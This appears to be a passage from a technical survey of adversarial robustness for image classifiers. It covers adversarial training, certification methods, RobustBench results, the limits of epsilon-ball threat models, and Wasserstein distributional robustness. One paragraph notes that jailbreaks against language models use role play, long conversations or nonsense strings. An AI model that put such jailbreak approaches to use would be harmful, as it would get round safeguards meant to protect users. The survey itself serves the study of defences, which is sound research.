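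The original proof shows that the worst-case loss rises when the weights move along the gradient, and wrongly concludes that the loss must fall when they move the other way. That would be true of a smooth function, but |θ| has a corner at zero and rises in both directions.

Exact ties may be rare in a real network, but near-ties seem common. Like Mądry's team before him, Cevher reports that attacks from different starting points end at points that are far apart but have similar losses. A training step of realistic size can then lower the loss at one of these points and raise it at another. Latorre and colleagues proposed a different update based on the correct reading of the theorem. On CIFAR-10, it improved robustness faster early in training and was more stable. But standard PGD training still did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, which are both very common, and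 the researchers said current theory could not explain why.

PGD may also miss the worst perturbation. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the gradient at a perturbation far from the worst can mislead the training, and that in practice people usually stop the search early. Mądry and colleagues argued in 2017 that a local maximum is still the true maximum of some smaller region, so training on it makes progress against attacks in that region. In their experiments, the loss on adversarial images fell steadily.

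Another problem is that the attacker maximises cross-entropy, which can favour a perturbation that doesn't fool the classifier over one that does. Suppose one perturbation leaves "cat", the true class, with a probability of 0.40 and two other classes with 0.30 each, while another gives "cat" 0.45, "dog" 0.50 and the third class 0.05. The first has the higher loss, 0.92 against 0.80, but only the second fools the classifier. Cevher describes an attack that avoids this by trying each wrong class in turn and maximising its lead over the true class. In CIFAR-10 experiments, training against this attack also prevented robust overfitting, in which a network's robust accuracy on new images falls late in training.

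### Why the exact worst case is out of reach

The loss can be complicated even inside a region as simple as the epsilon-ball. Most image networks use ReLU units, which leave positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive units, the network's scores are linear in the pixel values, so the worst image for that pattern is easy to find. But a network with only 100 units has up to 2^100 (about 10^30) patterns, and a single ball can contain a great many of them.

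Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) prove in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* that finding worst-case perturbations for ReLU networks is NP-hard. No known method solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the network, though some cases are easy and small networks are often manageable.

Gradient methods can miss the maximum of the inner problem because it is not concave. If the loss were concave, gradient ascent would reach the highest point from any start. A deep network's loss has many separate peaks, so the ascent may end on a lower one. Sinha and colleagues avoid this by replacing ReLUs with smooth units and the epsilon limit with a steep enough penalty, which together leave a single peak.

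An attack shows only that the worst-case loss is at least as high as the loss it reached. When an attack fails, the network may be robust on that image, or the attack may have been too weak. A certificate removes this doubt by proving that no permitted perturbation changes the network's answer.

### Certificates from intervals

The simplest certification methods propagate each pixel's range of values through the network, one layer at a time. An L-infinity ball suits them well because it already consists of a separate range for each pixel.

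Suppose an image has two pixels, with values of 0.6 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network has one layer of two ReLU units, one that adds the pixels and one that subtracts the second pixel from the first. The true class leads the other class by the adding unit's output minus the subtracting unit's output. The classifier is right as long as this lead is positive.

| Quantity | Clean image | Range at ε = 0.1 | Range at ε = 0.25 |
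|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel | 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.35 to 0.85 |
| Second pixel | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.15 to 0.65 |
| Adding unit | 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Subtracting unit, before ReLU | 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 | −0.3 to 0.7 |
| Subtracting unit, after ReLU | 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.7 |
| Lead of the true class | 0.8 | 0.4 to 1.2 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

The closed-form attack gives the range of each unit's value before the ReLU. This range extends on either side of the clean value by epsilon times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 when epsilon is 0.1. The lowest possible lead is the lowest output of the adding unit minus the highest output of the subtracting unit, which at this epsilon is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. Because this is positive, no permitted perturbation can fool the network.

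At an epsilon of 0.25, the bound is −0.2 and the proof fails, although the network is still safe because the true minimum is 0.3. The bound is too low because its calculation sets the first pixel to 0.35 for the adding unit and 0.85 for the subtracting unit, though the pixel can only have one value.

This error builds up from layer to layer, so interval bounds on a deep network are often useless unless the defender has trained the network to keep them tight. More careful methods track how the units depend on each other. Sinha and colleagues noted in 2017 that such methods had had some success but might be hard to scale to large networks.

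### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing works without analysing the network's internals. The defender adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and takes the most common answer. In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the method's standard guarantee, which applies to this voting classifier, not to the original network.

Suppose the network answers "cat" on 99% of the noisy copies. Moving the image moves all the copies with it. The best case for an attacker is a flat boundary at right angles to the move, with 1% of the copies already on the wrong side. In a Gaussian distribution, 1% lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so the attacker must move the image by 2.33 standard deviations of the noise before half the copies are on the wrong side and "cat" can lose the vote.

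In general, if the noise has standard deviation σ and the top class has a probability p above one half, the answer cannot change within an L2 distance of

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16, for pixel values between 0 and 1. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also makes the copies harder to classify, which lowers p.

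The defender has to estimate p from a sample, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if the network gives the same answer for all 100,000 noisy copies of an image, the defender can say with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 1.9 when σ = 0.5. Certifying that one image takes 100,000 runs of the network.

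The guarantee is much weaker for L-infinity limits on large images. If an attacker changes all n pixel values by epsilon, the L2 distance is ε√n, so an L2 radius of R covers an L-infinity ball with a radius of only R/√n. An L2 radius of 1.16 covers an epsilon of about 10.6/255 on an MNIST digit and 5.4/255 on a CIFAR-10 picture. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet networks, it covers 0.76/255, which is less than one step in an 8-bit pixel value.

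Adding more noise is impractical because it would leave very little of the picture to classify. To cover an epsilon of 4/255 on the larger image with p still at 0.99, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 2.6, more than two and a half times the full range from black to white.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

Most published results on large networks rely on strong attacks instead of proofs. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) reports robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried. It generally accepts only defences that give useful gradients, involve no randomness and do not run an optimisation loop when classifying. Defences that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder to run without making the network much more robust.

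The leading results are:

| Data and limit | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best robust network | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary network | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Best robust network | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The CIFAR-10 figures come from Croce and colleagues. The ImageNet figures come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares RobustBench's networks with ordinary ones. The ImageNet figure may be slightly too high, because Bunzel uses results from AutoAttack alone, while RobustBench also counts any stronger attacks that its maintainers know of. For one CIFAR-10 network, for example, Bunzel gives 75.28% and RobustBench gives 73.10%.

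On CIFAR-10, an attacker can make the best network misclassify about 20 in every 100 images, in addition to the 6 it gets wrong without an attack. Its robust accuracy is therefore about 74%, compared with 45.8% for Mądry's network in 2017. On RobustBench's list, the best entry from 2019 reached 59.53%, and the best from 2023 reached 71.07%. Progress has since slowed. Muthukumar and colleagues described it as having levelled off, and Bunzel found in July 2026 that the newest network on RobustBench dated from 2024.

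Robust networks are still less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones. Bunzel found that the average gap between networks of exactly the same design was about 8 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. The best robust ImageNet network is 12.2 points behind the best ordinary network of any design. Robust accuracy is also lower on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten, the leading network has a clean accuracy of 75.13% and a robust accuracy of 44.78% at 8/255.

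All of these networks choose from a fixed list of classes. A vision-language model instead answers questions about images in words, so the networks' scores cannot show how often a bounded perturbation would make it misperceive an image.

The scores also don't measure how close AutoAttack comes to the true worst case. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, point out that a high score can mean either a strong defence or a weak attack, and that rankings can change with epsilon. They tested their own combinations of attacks on 13 defended networks. Under the L-infinity norm, these did at least as well as AutoAttack on up to 10 networks.

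## What a small epsilon does and does not guarantee

The assumption that every image in an epsilon-ball keeps its true class does not always hold, since a ball around one handwritten digit can contain a different digit. The ball also leaves out many changes that people would consider harmless. For example, moving a picture by one pixel can take it far outside the ball.

### Harmless changes outside the ball

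In a 28 by 28 image of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, an attacker can flip every pixel between black and white by moving the pattern one pixel to the right. A person sees the same stripes, but the L-infinity distance is 255, the L2 distance is 7,140 and all 784 pixels differ. No image is further from the original under any of these norms. If the stripes are four pixels wide, only a quarter of the pixels change and the L2 distance halves, but the L-infinity distance is still 255 because moving even one hard edge between black and white changes some pixels by the full range.

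Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tested classifiers on rotated and shifted images in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*. The attacker could rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about a tenth of its size in each direction, which is 3 pixels on CIFAR-10. The attacker had only three numbers to choose, the angle and the two shifts, and so could try a grid of 775 combinations and keep the one the classifier handled worst.

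| Network | Clean accuracy | One random rotation and shift | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity adversarial training | 80.2% | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| MNIST, ordinary training | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, L-infinity adversarial training | 98.7% | 88.0% | 1.2% |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |

Adversarial training inside an L-infinity ball barely helped on CIFAR-10 and made the MNIST network much worse. Lost detail at the edges does not explain the errors, because an ordinary network still got only 6.6% of CIFAR-10 pictures right in the worst case when each was placed on a larger black canvas so that nothing was cut off.

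In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) measured two of these rotated and shifted CIFAR-10 pictures and found that each was at an L-infinity distance of at least 0.87 from its original, or about 222 levels out of 255. Enlarging the ball to include them would make it useless, because at an epsilon of 128 the ball around any image already contains a plain grey square.

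Gradient attacks also work poorly on rotations and shifts. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 200 steps of PGD left accuracy at 62.7%, while picking the worst of ten random transformations cut it to 20.1%. Engstrom and colleagues found that the loss has many local maxima as the angle and position vary, and gradient ascent gets stuck at them. A defense that trains on the worst of ten random transformations and classifies each picture by a vote over several transformed copies raised worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 82%.

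An attacker can also leave the object unchanged and alter its surroundings. Gilmer and colleagues attacked Mądry's adversarially trained MNIST network by changing only background pixels a short distance from the ink. The digits stayed readable, but the network's accuracy fell to zero. A cruder attack, which needed no knowledge of the network, drew a line across the digit at a random angle and typically caused an error within six tries.

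### Different digits inside the same ball

Norms can also place images of different classes too close together. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* lists some of the closest pairs of MNIST digits from different classes. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, one 7 and one 9 are only 3.21 apart in L2 distance. Changing every pixel by 0.3 in a random direction moves an image farther, by 8.4, but usually leaves the digit readable. L-infinity handles this case better, because the 7 and the 9 differ by 0.996 in at least one pixel.

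That comparison covers only digits already in MNIST, and an attacker can make new ones. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues did this in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) and called the results invariance adversarial examples. The attack changes an image's true class while the network's answer stays the same, which is the reverse of the usual attack.

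Their algorithm starts from a test digit and searches the training set for a similar digit of another class. It tries small rotations and shifts of each candidate to find the closest match, then alters the test digit towards that match within the chosen limit. One of the researchers also altered digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and clean digits. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a label that differed from the original.

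| Images | Share whose label changed |
|---|---|
| Clean digits | 0% |
| L-infinity 0.3, algorithm | 21% |
| L-infinity 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L-infinity 0.4, algorithm | 37% |
| L-infinity 0.4, by hand | 88% |
| L0, algorithm | 55% |

The successful L0 attacks changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. For at least a fifth of the digits tested, the ball with an epsilon of 0.3 contains an image that most people would read as another digit. This result matters most for published work, because Mądry and many others use that limit on MNIST.

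A certificate does not help when a change within the epsilon-ball alters the digit itself. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a proof that it keeps the original label throughout the 0.4 ball for at least 87% of test digits. On the algorithm's 100 images at that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people's new labels on only 63%. On the handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is sound, but it guarantees that the answer stays the same, which is wrong when the digit has changed.

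Networks trained more strongly against L-infinity attacks agreed with people less often when a perturbation changed the class people saw in an image. Among images perturbed at an epsilon of 0.4 that people assigned to a new class, an undefended network gave the new label for 51%, and a network adversarially trained at 0.3 did so for 16%.

Such a network can still score well on MNIST because the dataset is so uniform. For example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 is a fairly good clue to whether an MNIST digit is an 8. Nearly every pixel is close to 0 or 1, so a change of 0.4 rarely moves one across 0.5, and the count remains a useful clue under any attack inside the ball. But the count has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Networks that were also trained on rotated and shifted digits agreed with people more often, though still less often than an undefended network.

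Changing epsilon cannot remove both kinds of error. Suppose the nearest image of another class is 0.3 away from a clean digit, while a harmless shift of the same digit is 0.9 away. A network robust only up to 0.2 may get the shifted digit wrong. A network robust up to 0.9 must wrongly give the image of the other class the clean digit's label. A perfect distance measure would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as perfect classification, because if images of the same class were always closer together than images of different classes, a classifier could copy the label of the nearest known example.

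There is less evidence for colour photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which a change of 16/255, the largest that Kurakin's group used in most of its experiments, made a cat look like a printed shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class. On CIFAR-10, other researchers turned pictures of one class into pictures of another with changes of 32/255. The RobustBench limits of 8/255 and 4/255 are well below these sizes, so changes of true class are probably much rarer within them.

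### Testing people on bounded changes

Sharif and colleagues ran three online studies with 399 people to test whether a picture stays recognisable after a change with a small norm. Each person saw 25 pictures and chose one of ten labels for each. Some people saw clean pictures, some saw pictures changed to fool only a network, and some saw pictures changed by about the same amount to fool people too.

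| Limit | Clean pictures | Meant to fool only the network | Meant to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, about 5% of pixels, MNIST | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 of 6, CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity of 0.1, CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The figures are the share of answers that matched the original label. In the L-infinity study, the researchers ran PGD and adjusted the image after every step to either raise or lower its structural similarity to the original, a measure of image quality designed to match human judgement. Both versions stayed within an L-infinity distance of 0.1 from the original, but people's accuracy differed by 43 percentage points between them.

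An epsilon of 0.1 is about 25/255, three times the usual limit on CIFAR-10, and the images were thumbnails. Sharif and colleagues accept that a lower limit might make it impossible to fool people, but point out that it might also make attacks on the network fail. Around the same time, Elsayed and colleagues showed that adversarial examples could mislead people on larger images, though Sharif's group says those examples used larger perturbations than most attacks do.

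### Attackers with no need for subtlety

Even if a norm matched human perception perfectly, few real attackers would need to keep their changes within a small epsilon. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a product or service in which an attacker would need the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no convincing example. A less noticeable attack may go undetected for longer, but attackers will usually accept a visible change if they can't avoid one.

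In the best-known example, which many papers describe, an attacker slightly alters a stop sign to make a self-driving car miss it. The attacker could instead knock the sign over or put a bag on it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle and in any light. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a safe car has to cope with a missing sign anyway. Someone avoiding traffic cameras could spray a licence plate with a coating that overexposes the photograph. A person trying to get past both a face recognition system and a guard would do better with a realistic mask than with a pattern that fools only the software.

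Defences against perturbations within the epsilon-ball can help some attackers. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered images until the classifier misclassifies one. Mądry's adversarial training raised the error rate on clean CIFAR-10 images from 4.8% to 12.7%, so this attacker would need about 8 tries on average instead of 21.

Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with his colleagues about how much this matters. He argued that attackers often care less about the number of errors than about whether the errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. The fast method finds errors very predictably, even though it reaches only a tiny fraction of possible images. On this view, the right defence depends on how often attackers appear. Mądry's network loses 7.9 points of clean accuracy and gains 42.3 points under PGD,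 so it makes fewer errors overall only if more than about 16% of inputs are PGD attacks.

### A necessary test, within limits

Gilmer and colleagues write that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended the epsilon-ball as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, not as a description of a realistic attacker, and hoped its solution would carry over to harder problems. The best solutions so far come from training directly on the toy problem, and they do not seem to carry over.

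Testing a classifier inside the ball can still show that it is not robust. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call robustness inside the ball necessary but not sufficient for robustness in general. If an attacker can fool a classifier with changes too small to matter to a person, an attacker with more freedom can fool it as well. Passing the test shows nothing about how the classifier handles rotations, altered backgrounds or a visible patch stuck on an object. Failing the test is evidence against robustness only if epsilon is small enough that no change within the ball alters the true label. On MNIST with an epsilon of 0.4, some changes within the ball turn one digit into another, so a perfect classifier would change its answer and fail the test.

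Rando and colleagues argue that language model security lacks even a bound like epsilon against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce harmful text despite its safeguards. An image classifier's correct answer depends on the input, so it makes sense to limit how far an attacker can move from a particular picture. Harmful text is unacceptable whatever the prompt, so there is no natural starting point from which to measure distance. Attackers may use role play, long conversations or strings of nonsense, and some studies also let them retrain the model.

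Jailbreak research has no precise description of the permitted inputs, which makes progress hard to measure. Researchers can compare two image defences at an epsilon of 8/255, but two jailbreak defences may have been tested against quite different attackers. Certified defences also depend on such a description. People still find stronger jailbreaks than automated searches do, whereas gradient attacks on images outperform people. Even for images, Rando's group describes robustness to small perturbations as largely unsolved after a decade of work.

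### Rankings that depend on epsilon

A score at one epsilon also doesn't show how quickly a network's accuracy falls as epsilon grows. Scionis and colleagues measured this for 30 defended networks. For each image, they used several attacks to search for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. The robust accuracy at a given epsilon is the share of images whose smallest perturbation exceeds it, so one set of searches produces a whole curve of accuracy against epsilon.

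A network that is more robust than another at one epsilon can be less robust at a larger one. On CIFAR-10 under the L2 norm, a network trained against L-infinity attacks had a robust accuracy of 70.3% at the standard epsilon of 0.5, while one trained against attacks in three norms together had 58.9%. At larger epsilons, the second network had the higher robust accuracy.

The researchers ranked the defences with AutoAttack at ten values of epsilon. Under L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places. Under L-infinity, all 10 ImageNet models moved by at least two. Some movement is inevitable, because at an epsilon of zero the ranking depends only on clean accuracy. Under L-infinity, Scionis's group found only one pair of networks that changed order above the standard limit, which suggests that most of the movement on ImageNet happens below it.

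A network's ranking also depends on the norm. The CIFAR-10 network that ranked first over the whole L-infinity curve came 13th under L0, 14th under L1 and 16th under L2.

Scionis and colleagues propose a score that doesn't require choosing a single epsilon. A network's score is the area under its curve divided by the area under the curve of a hypothetical network, one that resists attacks on each image as well as the best real network in the pool does. The two CIFAR-10 networks whose curves cross have almost equal scores, 59.5% and 60.4%.

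The score depends on which networks are in the pool, and an average over the whole curve can hide weakness at the perturbation sizes that matter for a particular use. It also measures each perturbation with a norm, so it does not address the problem of harmless shifts or altered digits.

### Measuring the direction of a change

Other researchers have tried to replace the norm. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) measures how much brightness must move between pixels and how far, so shifting an image slightly counts as a small change. Structural similarity does not reliably match human judgement. Sharif and colleagues found a score of only 0.36 out of 1 between a picture of a horse and a slightly rotated and shifted copy. Photographs of two different animals scored 0.89, while one of those photographs and a noisy copy of it scored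 0.77. Distances based on neural networks match human judgement better, but attackers can fool those networks too.

Muthukumar and colleagues proposed limiting Projected Displacement, which depends on how far a change moves an image towards examples of other classes. A change of the same size in another direction may have little or no Projected Displacement.

For a clean image x, the method starts with a set of training images from other classes. On ImageNet, it uses 50 from each class. The line from x to one of these images, x̃, gives an unsafe direction, u, which is the difference between the two images scaled to length 1. The threat of a perturbation δ is then

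$$d(x,\delta)=\max_{\tilde{x}}\;\frac{\max(\delta\cdot u,\;0)}{\tfrac12\lVert \tilde{x}-x\rVert_2}$$

The product δ·u is the distance the perturbation moves the image in the unsafe direction. If the perturbation moves it the other way, δ·u is negative and the inner maximum replaces it with zero. The denominator is half the distance to the other image, on the rough assumption that the true class changes halfway there. The outer maximum is the value for the most dangerous direction, so a threat of 1 means the image has moved halfway towards some example of another class.

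Suppose an image has two pixels, both with a value of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two examples of another class are A at (1.0, 0.4) and B at (0.7, 0.8). Their distances from the image are 0.6 and 0.5, so the denominators are 0.3 and 0.25. The unsafe directions are (1, 0), toward A, and (0.6, 0.8), toward B.

| Perturbation | L-infinity | L2 | Towards A | Towards B | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
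| (0.3, 0.3) | 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.3 ÷ 0.3 = 1 | 0.42 ÷ 0.25 = 1.68 | 1.68 |
| (−0.3, 0.3) | 0.3 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.06 ÷ 0.25 = 0.24 | 0.24 |
| (−0.3, −0.3) | 0.3 | 0.42 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three perturbations have the same size under both norms. The first takes the image to (0.7, 0.7), very close to B, and has by far the highest threat. The third moves away from both examples and has no threat. Because the directions start from the clean image, the same perturbation could have a different threat on another image. Researchers call such a measure anisotropic because it depends on direction, and local because it depends on the starting point.

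The threat grows in proportion to the perturbation, so if the limit is 1 and an attack produces a threat of 1.68, dividing the whole perturbation by 1.68 brings the threat down to 1. Muthukumar and colleagues also give a slower method that finds the nearest permitted perturbation.

An idealised version of the method uses the real boundary between classes instead of the halfway point. With this version, a perfect classifier is provably fully robust at a threat of 1, which an L-infinity ball does not guarantee.

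The researchers tested the practical version of Projected Displacement on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with 30 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise, compression and fog, each at five strengths. They treated all of these corruptions as harmless, and the differences between photographs of different classes as harmful. Any L-infinity limit that excluded the harmful changes also excluded many of the harmless ones. Projected Displacement separated most of the harmless changes from the harmful ones, about as well as DreamSim, a neural network tuned on human judgements of similarity. Strong weather effects still received high threat scores, but they also hid much of the picture.

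Replacing one whole photograph with another is an easy case for this method, because the method derives its unsafe directions from differences between whole photographs. The test does not measure how well the method would catch a subtle edit that turns a 3 into a 5.

Muthukumar and colleagues also re-evaluated RobustBench's ImageNet networks at an L-infinity limit of 16/255, adding their own limit to exclude unsafe changes. The best network's robust accuracy rose from 25% to 32%. Another network's accuracy rose from 4% to 17%, overtaking that of a network that had started just ahead of it. Robust accuracy was bound to rise, since the attacker had fewer options. The researchers also ran AutoAttack under the L-infinity limit and applied the new limit only afterwards, so an attack designed for both limits from the start might find more errors.

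Users can give the method information about the task. With a mask that marks the main object, the method ignores changes to the background. In one example, the mask reduced the threat of a background change from 1.4 to 0 and raised the threat of a change to the object from 0.68 to 1.78. Another version gives more weight to changes that move an image towards a similar class, such as from one breed of dog to another.

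## Penalties on the distance between distributions

Every limit described so far applies to one image at a time, whereas a distributional limit applies to the whole collection of images that a classifier receives. The attacker may replace the original data distribution with any other close enough to it, which can mean changing some images a lot and others not at all. A penalty sets no cap on the distance between the two distributions, but subtracts more from the attacker's objective as that distance grows.

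Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) means training a model against the worst nearby distribution. It is a min-max problem like adversarial training, except that the attacker chooses a distribution instead of a separate perturbation for each image. DRO therefore needs a measure of distance between distributions, and most work on adversarial examples uses the Wasserstein distance.

### Measuring how far a distribution has moved

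The Wasserstein distance is the least cost of moving probability so that one distribution becomes another. A plan for the move, called a coupling, pairs original images x with altered images x′. If d is a distance between images, such as the L-infinity norm of their difference, then

$$W_p(P,Q)=\Big(\inf_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[d(x,x')^p\big]\Big)^{1/p},\qquad W_\infty(P,Q)=\inf_{\pi}\ \sup_{\pi}\, d(x,x')$$

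where π ranges over all couplings of P and Q, and "inf" is the lowest value that they reach or approach. The supremum in the second formula is the largest distance between paired images, ignoring pairs with zero probability. W₁ is therefore an average distance, W₂ a root mean square and W∞ a maximum.

Take four equally likely images of one pixel each, with values of 10, 20, 30 and 40, and two ways of altering them:

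| Altered values | W₁ | W₂ | W∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 22, 32, 42 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 14, 20, 30, 40 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

W₂ is the same in both cases, although the second attacker moves one image twice as far and leaves the other three alone.

The distance uses whichever pairing makes it smallest, so swapping two images, which leaves the collection unchanged, adds nothing to it. Labels need separate treatment, because otherwise an attacker could relabel a cat as a dog. Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*, prevent this by making the distance between examples with different labels infinite, as do Sinha and colleagues.

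### The epsilon-ball as a limit on the largest move

An attacker confined to the epsilon-ball is already a distributional attacker, whose limit is on W∞:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\ell(x+\delta,\,y)\Big]\;=\;\sup_{Q:\,W_\infty(P,Q)\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(x',y)\big]$$

The left side of the equation is the average loss when the attacker finds the worst perturbation of each image. The right side is the average loss under the worst distribution the attacker can reach without moving any image by more than epsilon. Khim and Loh (2019), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, prove that the two sides are equal for any loss that is continuous or takes only finitely many values.

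The attacker on the left replaces each image with the worst one in its ball, and the altered images form a new distribution. Pairing each altered image with its original gives a coupling in which no pair is more than epsilon apart, so the attacker on the right could also choose this distribution. The right side is therefore at least as large as the left.

For the other direction, if a distribution Q is within W∞ distance epsilon of the original distribution, some coupling pairs every image in Q with an original at most epsilon away. The definition guarantees only couplings that come arbitrarily close to this, so Khim and Loh use the compactness of the ball to find a limit of a sequence of them. Each image in Q then lies in its partner's ball, so its loss is no higher than the worst loss in that ball. Averaging over the pairs shows that the right side cannot exceed the left. Splitting an image's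 probability among several altered versions doesn't help the attacker, because the worst single version is at least as damaging as any mixture.

*The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) gives conditions under which the result holds for the 0-1 loss, which counts errors. In this case, the result rests on the fact that the largest share of images the attacker can push into a region equals the share that started within epsilon of it. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey, concludes more generally that ordinary adversarial training is DRO with an infinity-Wasserstein limit.

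The constraint is also an extreme kind of penalty. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) writes it as a transport cost that is zero for moves of up to epsilon and infinite for longer ones.

### What an average limit allows

A limit on W₂ restricts only the mean squared distance. An attacker can use up a budget of ε² by moving every image by ε, or by moving 1% of the images by 10ε and leaving the rest alone, since 1% of 100ε² is ε². If ε is 8/255, the images in that 1% can change by 80/255, almost a third of the way from black to white.

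This freedom can greatly reduce a network's accuracy. Suppose a network misclassifies one of ten images without any attack. The nearest error is 0.5ε away for three of the others and 1.5ε away for the remaining six. An epsilon-ball attacker can fool the network on the three, which leaves it 60% accurate. An attacker with the same radius in W₂ can move the images by squared distances that total up to 10ε². Fooling the network on the three uses 0.75ε², and each of the other six requires 2.25ε², so the attacker can fool it on four more images and reduce its accuracy to 20%.

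At the same radius, a finite-order limit is at least as hard on the defender as the epsilon-ball. If no image moves by more than epsilon, the average move can't exceed epsilon either, so the finite-order attacker can make every change the epsilon-ball attacker can. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) shows that this ordering still holds when the defender picks the best possible classifier against each attacker.

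Linear regression shows the gap exactly. Let r be a model's error on a data point and θ its weights. Under an L2 epsilon-ball, the attacker can add ε‖θ‖₂ to the size of every error. For an attacker with a W₂ limit, Mehrabi and colleagues derive a worst-case squared error of

$$\Big(\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[r^2]}+\epsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_2\Big)^2$$

Suppose half the points have an error of 0 and half an error of 2, and ε‖θ‖₂ is 1. The epsilon-ball attacker raises the errors to 1 and 3, for a mean square of 5. The W₂ attacker leaves the first half alone and adds about 1.41 to each error of 2, for a mean square of 5.83. The same increase in error adds more to the squared loss when the error is already large, so the W₂ attacker does best by concentrating on points the model already handles badly.

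With an order below 2, the attacker can increase the mean squared error without limit. Under a W₁ limit of 1, for example, an attacker may move one data point in a million by a million units. If the model's error on that point grows by the same amount, the mean squared error rises by about a million, and moving fewer points farther adds even more. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (2026) excludes orders below 2 for this reason. The problem does not arise for images because pixel values have a fixed range.

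A distributional limit can also make training more cautious than an epsilon-ball attacker requires. Khim and Loh compare the penalties that the two approaches add to the training loss for a linear classifier with the hinge loss, which is zero once the margin is large enough. The distributional penalty is epsilon times the size of the weights. The epsilon-ball penalty is that amount multiplied by the share of training points whose loss is above zero under attack. If that share is 5%, the distributional penalty is 20 times as large.

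### Charging for the shift

The worst distribution within a given Wasserstein distance is hard to find for a deep network. Sinha and colleagues dropped the fixed radius and charged the attacker a price γ for each unit of transport cost:

$$\min_\theta\ \sup_{P}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell(\theta;z)]-\gamma\,W_c(P,P_0)\Big\}$$

Here P₀ is the original distribution, z is an image with its label, and W_c is the least average cost of turning P₀ into P. The cost c is usually the squared L2 distance, in which case W_c is the square of W₂.

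The attacker's problem then splits into a separate problem for each image. The worst-case value is the average over P₀ of

$$\varphi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)=\sup_{z}\big\{\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\big\}$$

which Sinha and colleagues call the robust surrogate. The attacker changes each image for as long as the extra loss is worth the price.

A duality result connects the price to a fixed limit ρ on the average cost:

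$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;z)]\;=\;\inf_{\gamma\ge 0}\Big\{\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\varphi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)]\Big\}$$

The loss is the sum of two parts, the loss minus the penalty and the penalty itself. For any attack within the distance limit ρ, the first part averages at most the surrogate and the second averages at most γρ. Every penalty weight γ therefore gives an upper bound on the average loss the attacker can cause. It is harder to prove that the best choice of γ makes this bound exact, even though the loss may have many peaks.

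Suppose every image has one pixel, and changing it by d raises the loss by 4d + 3d². With a limit of 1 on the mean squared change, the attacker does best by moving every pixel by 1, which raises the loss by 7. With a price γ, the attacker maximises 4d + 3d² − γd² instead:

| Price γ | Attacker's best change | Surrogate | Bound when ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
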